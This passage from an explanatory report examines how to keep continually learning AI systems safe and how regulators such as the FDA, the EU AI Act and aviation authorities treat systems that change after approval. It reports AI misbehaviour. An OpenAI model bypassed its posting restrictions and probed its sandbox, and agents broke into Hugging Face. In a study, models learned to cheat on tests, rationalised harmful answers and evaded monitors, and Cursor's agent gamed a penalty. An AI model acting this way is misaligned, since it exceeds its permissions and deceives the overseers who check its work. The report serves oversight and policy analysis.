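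Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules of this general kind. They also suggest "gated adaptation", which stops a system from accumulating more experience than evaluators can reliably predict. With the 30-update expiry date from the section on testing, the assistant would stop learning after 30 nights and resume only after passing a new test. They report no experiments on either the update rules or gated adaptation.

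The company could also refuse to train on outputs that a monitor rejects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a version in which the system produces new outputs until the monitor approves one, and learns only then. The essay applies the same rule to outputs that another model has edited. The essay predicts little loss of ability but reports no test of this.

Discarding examples can backfire, as when Cursor's agent learned to issue invalid commands to avoid a penalty. Requiring the system to produce an approved output before moving on would remove some of that incentive. But the approved outputs would still include any harmful ones the monitor missed, so the system might learn the faults that the monitor can't detect.

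### Retraining on intended character

The same essay suggests a little character training before each daily release, citing a 2026 protocol by Jackson and colleagues, apparently Cursor's five-hour cycle. The cycle Jackson and colleagues describe includes no character training, so it shows that frequent retraining is practical but not that the suggested safeguard works.

A more direct test gives mixed results. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking those rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

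Without character training, the share of these requests that received seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. With character training, it had reached 60 per cent by then, but after 120 steps it was almost as high as without it. When the researchers also rewarded answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts during this training, the share after 120 steps was 65 per cent. Character training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed the rise about as much, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

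The character-trained models gave 92 per cent of their harmful answers after reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34 per cent. Reviewers who rely on the model's reasoning might therefore find a plausible excuse instead of an obvious violation.

The second experiment is closer to the coding assistant's work. Khursheed and colleagues trained models in programming environments that rewarded cheating on tests. Character training didn't prevent the models from learning to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. But the character-trained models still cheated less on short text tasks unlike the training environments.

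The researchers used one small model and deliberately rewarded bad behaviour. The company's nightly training might push less strongly against the rules, in which case a little character training might offset it. Until someone measures that, removing the reward for skipped tests seems more reliable than trying to counteract it with character training.

### Automatic pauses

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" that stop or reverse learning when behaviour becomes unpredictable. The coding company could predict a range that should contain each night's test score 95 per cent of the time, and stop training if two of the last five scores fell outside their ranges. If the predictions are sound and the nights are independent, that happens by chance in about 2 per cent of five-night periods.

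The researchers haven't tested circuit breakers on a learning system. A steady decline could also be predictable, so the company would still need fixed limits and the alerts that suspend training. Pausing learning leaves the current version in use, with any fault it has already learned. If the fault is serious, the company has to suspend the assistant itself or restore an earlier version.

### Undoing what the system has learned

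A note is the easiest update to remove, but deleting the engineer's note about slow tests fully removes its effect only if no summary, skill file or training run has used it.

Restoring an earlier snapshot is the dependable way to remove a lesson from the weights. Suppose the company discovers on night 60 that the adapter learned a bad habit on night 40. Going back to the night 39 snapshot removes the habit, along with anything useful learned in the 21 nights since. The company can remove the bad examples and train again on the rest of the later data, but engineers produced that data while working with the faulty assistant, so some of the remaining examples may contain the same habit.

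The company should keep snapshots for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed, and keep the original permanently. A full copy of a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of nightly copies would need nearly 20 terabytes. Adapters are much smaller, but large memory banks can also make frequent snapshots expensive.

An operator might want to train away only the unwanted lesson and keep the useful learning, which is known as unlearning. The Oxford researchers say that nobody can yet do this reliably, though they cite no experiment. Even if a behaviour stops appearing in tests, the operator can't be sure the lesson is gone, because the behaviour may return with different wording or after more training. Instructions may not help either. Khursheed and colleagues gave their models the constitution again and inserted reminders into their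 reasoning, but neither measure brought harmful answers close to their earlier level. The cleanest way to remove a single lesson is to return to a snapshot from before it and retrain without the example that taught it, which again requires complete training records.

### Copies that survive a rollback

Restoring one part of the system can fail if another part still stores what was learned. If the company restores the adapter but not the shared skill file, the assistant will read the unwanted shortcut again the next morning, and the next round of training may put it back into the weights. The company should stop all learning and block writes to shared memory before restoring anything. It should then restore the connected parts together and search engineers' laptops for copied files.

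Copies of what a system has learned may be impossible to recall once they are outside the company. In its account of long-horizon models, OpenAI describes how its internal model bypassed restrictions and posted a result to a public GitHub project, although its instructions allowed it to post only to Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cited the result, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during another company's test. The result was a harmless training technique, but a faulty skill or a leaked password could spread in the same way.

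Sometimes the company will have to shut the assistant down completely. Its staff must stop every running copy, revoke the logins, cancel scheduled jobs and prevent automatic restarts. They should keep a disconnected copy for investigation, since deleting everything would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A shutdown doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done. Engineers need a way to keep working during a shutdown, such as using the original frozen version, or managers will be reluctant to order one. The company should rehearse rollback and shutdown, because a snapshot that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete.

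### OpenAI's pause and restoration of an internal model

OpenAI's account, published on 20 July 2026, describes a real case of a model being paused and returned to service. The model was a general-purpose system built to work on one problem for very long periods. It did not keep learning from use. OpenAI changed its weights by deliberate retraining, and the problem was persistence within long tasks.

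During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. For the GitHub submission, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that could examine a whole sequence of actions and pause a session. Users were also better able to inspect the model's work.

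OpenAI then replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to the company, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, such as failed attempts to connect to other employees' machines. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

This supports the basic procedure of starting with a few users, pausing, repairing, retesting on known failures and returning gradually. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, without counts or an outside check. The replay used incidents that OpenAI had already studied, and it covered only one internal system. In July 2026, other safeguards failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A learning system would be harder to restore because the company would also have to decide which learned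 changes to keep, and the same fault could return when learning resumed.

### What restraint costs

The commercial objection to slow approval is that companies with it will lose customers to companies without it. Jackson and colleagues give a technical reason for speed. Their training works best when the data come from the version of the model being trained. Data from older versions make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A five-day trial therefore delays improvements and may also make them less effective.

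How much a company loses by requiring approval for updates depends on whether its assistant falls further behind over time. If learning improves an assistant by 0.1 points a night and approval takes eight nights, the version that needs approval stays 0.8 points behind the one that doesn't, as long as both improve at the same rate. But the gap could widen if faster improvement attracts more users, whose data speed up improvement further. No published comparison shows which happens in a real market.

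Approval can also protect performance. Tayebati and colleagues' gate rejected some changes that would have fixed one task but damaged others, and a competitor without a gate would have kept them. Very fast cycles may also be less valuable for longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users of future agents to return only every few hours to judge a finished piece of work, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer.

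*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* offers two ways to limit the commercial disadvantage. Developers could have systems learn through readable text, which may be enough to automate most office jobs, as HunterJay argues in a post. The earlier experiments showed that text-based memory improves agents without changing their weights, but nobody has shown that it can support most office jobs for months. Developers could also release only tested snapshots and keep the faster-learning system inside the company.

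Text in the context window may not be enough for the most difficult research. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, doubts that a model could invent whole new fields, then build more fields on those, while keeping all the new knowledge in its context window. He thinks such learning would require changing the model's weights, if language models can do it at all. According to the essay, open-source developers are also likely to release systems without firm limits on learning once the technology is common. If those systems are much more capable, other companies will be under pressure to follow. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed controls are voluntary, and that only some developers will adopt them in response to market and reputational pressure.

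## Meeting the rules for systems that change after approval

Many rules apply to a product as it was approved, so a company can break the law even if it tests every update and keeps every snapshot. Few of these rules cover the coding assistant, but several can apply to a program that reads lung scans or ranks job applications.

### Rules tied to the released model

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Compute has served as a rough proxy for ability. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in December 2025 that compute will become a worse proxy if models gain abilities from the people who use them. There would then be at least as many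 different models as users, and the original training run would reveal little about any of them.

Audits before release have the same weakness. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory starts using a model after its audit, and the work there slowly makes the model better at helping to build a biological weapon.

An October 2026 opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint adds that small models could become far more capable than their size suggests while staying below every threshold. Its evidence is the MIT experiment in which a model wrote its own training notes, but solving eight hand-picked puzzles doesn't show that a small model can acquire dangerous abilities this way.

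*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. These can come from more computing power while the model answers, better surrounding software, or restricted material such as classified data. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The paper lists continual learning as a future source of such gains, but the coding assistant's saved scripts and skill files resemble the software gains it already describes, so part of the problem exists today.

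They suggest that testers ask what somebody with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do. For a learning system, that time should include months of use. They also want rules for model developers, companies that build products on models, and cloud providers, and for the powers people delegate to AI agents.

All of these alternatives share some of the original problem. Wilf-Townsend points out that rules about a developer's conduct are somewhat less effective if the important changes happen after release. Goemans and colleagues add that such rules do little about openly available models. They also accept that many striking demonstrations relied on frontier models, so they want to supplement model-level rules rather than replace them. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in where regulators direct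 their attention. They call for better measurement of gains that come from outside the model, because without it nobody can tell how many dangerous systems a compute threshold would miss.

### Predetermined change plans for medical devices

Medicine has the most developed alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had authorised were typically "locked", and that changes to them would likely need a fresh review. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change plan along with a device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

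A plan has three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists each intended change and the performance it should achieve.
2. The **modification protocol** covers data, retraining, performance tests and the procedure for releasing an update. The manufacturer has to fix the pass marks in advance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the release procedure also covers monitoring in real use and the criteria for a rollback.
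3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, against the unmodified device.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it correctly ignores) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains it, and processing becomes 20 per cent faster with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original. This change needs no new application. If the manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover dosing and the change could significantly affect safety.

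A plan can cover retraining to improve performance, new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and use in a particular group of patients within the approved population, but the device must keep its intended use. FDA generally requires a new application for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, for one made by a method other than the plan's, and for a revision of the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

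The rules also limit gradual shifts in the baseline against which new devices are judged. Many devices reach the US market because FDA finds them equivalent to an earlier device. If that earlier device has a plan for changes, the new device must match the version from before any planned changes. The baseline can still move if the manufacturer later obtains clearance for the changed version, but FDA reviews that version first.

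### Whether a medical device may update itself

FDA's guidance allows devices that learn and update without a person deciding to release each change. Nicholas Petrick of FDA confirmed at the webinar that it applies to "continuously learning or adaptive AI". The manufacturer must state whether updates happen automatically, how often they happen, and whether every device changes in the same way. A plan can let devices in different hospitals adapt differently if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify this. FDA advises manufacturers to set firm boundaries for automatic updates and to discuss them with the agency before applying.

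Each change must still be specific and testable. In practice, an automatic update would need to pass an automatic test before use, with a pass mark that FDA has seen. A plan for the coding assistant that promised only "better help for engineers" would fail this standard because nobody could list the changes it covered. A general-purpose medical chatbot would have the same problem. FDA officials say the guidance covers generative AI, but the guidance contains no recommendations specific to it. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a June 2026 brief from the Congressional Research Service, counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of them generative.

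Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Only 72 per cent of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how users would learn of a change. Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent. For both counts to be right, only 15 of the other 626 devices in Dabek's sample could have had plans, so the two teams probably counted plans or devices differently. On either count, at least four in five devices had none.

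*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one plan in use for Fibresolve, a locked device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The manufacturer retrained the device under the plan and tested it on patients whose data it hadn't used for training. Overall accuracy had to meet the same targets as the original device, and results for subgroups of patients had to be no worse than in the previous version. The fixed targets limit how far overall accuracy can slip over successive updates, but the subgroup check sets no such limit because it compares each version only with the one before.

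Fibresolve doesn't learn between releases, and Eglovitch gives no figure for plans that allow automatic updates. Plans can legally allow such updates, but there is much better evidence that they are used for occasional, tested releases than for devices that change themselves.

### Watching performance after approval

Even a good plan can't anticipate every change in a hospital. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* argues that approvals rely mostly on past data, which can't cover every situation a device will encounter. For instance, if a hospital replaces its MRI machines with stronger ones, the images change and a program's accuracy may fall. Surveillance after approval focuses on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, and regulators have done little systematic checking of whether devices remain accurate.

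A loss of accuracy can easily escape that kind of surveillance. Suppose a hospital scans 50 patients with tumours each month, and the program's sensitivity falls from 94 to 88 per cent. It then misses six tumours a month instead of three. Each miss looks like an ordinary error, so nobody reports a malfunction. One month of confirmed diagnoses is not enough to distinguish the fall from chance, but six months would be. Somebody has to collect those diagnoses and compare them with the program's results.

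Drug regulators already check the safety of medicines after approval. Clinical trials and records of real use at that stage have revealed safety problems and led to the withdrawal of some medicines. Such checks are even more important for a device that learns, because the device can change as well as the hospital. If each hospital's copy learns separately, the manufacturer also needs separate results for each hospital, and a small hospital may take years to produce enough.

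### Learned and learning systems in aircraft

Aviation regulators distinguish more sharply between AI that is fixed once in service and AI that keeps learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls the first kind learned AI and the second learning AI, and treats learning AI as a separate and harder problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before they enter service.

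In aircraft certification, an authority approves a design, and every aircraft of that type has to conform to it. If the software on two aircraft learned from different flights, they would no longer share a design, and neither might match the approved one. Testing can't easily show that the changed software is safe. For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, and a software update could make those hours irrelevant.

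An aircraft manufacturer can still learn from experience by collecting flight data, retraining the system on the ground and seeking approval for the new version. This slows improvement, but pilots and inspectors know which version they have.

### The EU AI Act and a hiring program

The EU AI Act permits high-risk systems that keep learning and sets conditions for them. Suppose a software maker sells a retail chain a program that ranks job applications. Every week the program retrains on which applicants the store managers invited to interview. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the full set of duties applies.

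**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the program so that people can understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its rankings, and halt it safely. Weekly retraining makes the program's abilities and limits harder to understand, because the description of limits supplied with it may soon be wrong. The stop control also needs to halt retraining, or the program could change while its rankings are halted.

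**Article 15** requires makers of learning systems to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In such a loop, a biased output affects the data from which the system learns next. Suppose 100 people apply, 30 of them with a career break. The program puts four of those 30 in its top 20, and the managers read only the top 20. They invite half of each group they read about, which makes two people with a break and eight without. As a share of all applicants, the invitation rates are

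2 / 30 ≈ 6.7 per cent with a career break, and 8 / 70 ≈ 11.4 per cent without.

A program that learns from these rates will mark down career breaks, even though the managers treated both groups alike and the difference came from the program's own earlier ranking. To weaken this loop, the maker could train the program only on applications that managers read and add a few randomly chosen applications to every list.

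Under Articles 3(23) and 43(4), the program needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the program's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the maker determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

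The maker could therefore document the weekly retraining, a minimum accuracy and the largest acceptable gap between groups of applicants. If the program learns to give more weight to forklift licences, the plan covers it. If the retailer starts using the program to choose whom to promote, its purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. If retraining widens the gap beyond the limit, that is probably a substantial modification too, even though nobody chose it.

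The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changing a medical device before the device goes on sale, but under the EU AI Act, makers of hiring programs assess their own systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how detailed a description of future changes must be. A maker could write a vague one, and an authority might not read it until something went wrong. A careful maker would state each permitted change along with a test that the changed system could fail.

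Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the program is in use, following a written plan. Under Article 26, the retailer must follow the maker's instructions, suspend use if it sees a serious risk, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee the program. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become subject to the maker's duties. In this case the program learns from the managers' decisions, but the maker built the learning mechanism, so the contract should state who is responsible for the result.

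An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties. They start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how manufacturers in the EU often sell a static model to avoid the paperwork of a new assessment, which a change to a medical device may trigger. The reform would add predetermined change plans to medical device law, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. With innovative devices, foreseeing them is often impossible.

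### General-purpose models and later changes

The EU has separate rules for the general-purpose models that such products are built on. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The coding assistant would never get there. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the company's model has 27 billion weights and trains on 10 million tokens a night, each night takes

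6 × 27 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original training took 10²⁴ operations, the company could train every night for about 560 years before reaching a third of that. Its notes and skill files would add nothing to the total, because writing them involves no training. Yet in the experiments on drift, stored strategies alone cut a coding agent's refusals nearly in half.

When a developer goes on training its own model, the Commission treats the later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties continue. Goemans and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for these models already includes monitoring after release.

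California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law doesn't specify when small nightly changes add up to a substantial modification, so a developer could treat each one as minor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's law and probably leaves the same gap. Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, however the model changed, but those reports come only after something has gone wrong.

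The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance on monitoring AI systems in use. The guidance is voluntary, so it creates no duty to review a changed model.

### Who pays when a learning system does harm

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability problem with an example involving three parties. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the product over a long period and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent may understand the product least. The software company brought the model into an industry with its own risks and laws. The developer knows the most about models in general but no longer controls this one.

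The Mint article proposes a simple rule, modelled on the law for household electricity. Early wiring gave people shocks and started fires, and the law came to hold the power company responsible only as far as the meter. Similarly, an AI developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and its liability would end there. Whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable, so the insurance agent would have to pay however careful the agent had been. The rule doesn't settle whether the software company counts as a developer or a deployer, since it deploys the developer's model but is a developer from the agent's point of view.

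Strict liability would spare the client from having to prove which of three businesses was careless, and it might lead agents to demand guarantees from their suppliers. But it relies on agents being able to prevent the harm, or at least to notice it. Suppose the product comes to reject 15 per cent of applicants from one racial group and 10 per cent of the rest. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would typically move that five-point difference by about 4.7 points in either direction, so an agent could conclude little from it. A software company with 1,000 such agents could pool their results and see the difference clearly. But if each agent's copy learns separately, the average may hide a few badly biased copies, so the company would also need to send test applications to individual copies.

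The comparison with electricity also fails because a household's wiring doesn't alter the current, whereas the supplier of a learning product decides what it can learn from and how quickly. The condition on developers is also hard to meet. Nobody has shown how to build safeguards that reliably survive continual learning, so on a strict reading developers would never earn the protection of the meter.

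Matching liability to control makes more sense. The software company should be liable for failing to test the copies, since only it can both see the pattern and change the product. The agent should be liable for ignoring a warning or deliberately steering the product. The developer should be liable for the update mechanism it supplied and what it told customers about the risks. Wilf-Townsend also thinks there is a strong case for holding users responsible when they intentionally modify a model to break the law. He adds that some of these users will be hard to find or unable to pay, so lawsuits can't replace supervision.

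### What closer supervision costs

Checking what a copy has learned may require someone to read what it learned about people. An insurance product's memory could contain details of clients' illnesses, and the hiring program's training data could contain rejected applications. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies would raise privacy concerns. Monitoring would be more intrusive if the copies ran on users' own computers instead of the developer's servers.

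Goemans and colleagues examine a narrower option for cloud providers, in which an automatic filter looks for signs of serious misuse. The provider inspects particular records only if the filter finds such signs, computing use jumps unusually, and the customer has no known legitimate reason for the jump. They doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable, and critics consider identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. This process would also miss ordinary drift, because a hiring program can slowly become unfair without using an unusual amount of computing. To detect such drift, the program's maker could run fixed tests on the customer's own servers and receive only the failure counts, which would protect applicants' data.

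Small operators pay more per employee for the same supervision. If testing a separately learning copy costs €20,000 a year, that is €100 per employee at a company of 200 and €2,000 at a company of ten. Strict liability could put the smaller company out of business if its system learned one harmful behaviour that the company had no means of detecting. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing developers could favour established ones. Suppliers can spread the cost by testing for all their customers, and a small operator can choose a frozen version. A regulator could reasonably demand less where each update has narrow, known effects, but an operator's small size is a poor reason to demand less, because a small clinic's faulty program can injure a patient as badly as a large hospital's.

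Most of these regulations do not cover the coding assistant while it only helps to write software. If the company started using the assistant's notes to rate its engineers' performance, it would probably become a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| Regime | What triggers a new review | Who must monitor | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A significant change outside the authorised plan, or a change to the plan | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; FDA through seizure or an injunction |
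| EU high-risk systems | A substantial modification that the maker did not determine in advance | The maker; the operator during use | The people overseeing it; the operator; national authorities |
| EU general-purpose models | No fixed trigger for the original developer; another company takes on duties above one third of the original training compute | The developer, if the model poses systemic risk | The developer; the European Commission |
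| Aircraft | A new version of a learned system; current guidance does not cover learning in service | The manufacturer and the airline | The airline; the aviation authority |
| California and New York frontier-model laws | In California, a substantial modification, as the developer defines it; probably similar in New York | The developer, which must report serious incidents | The developer; state authorities can seek fines |
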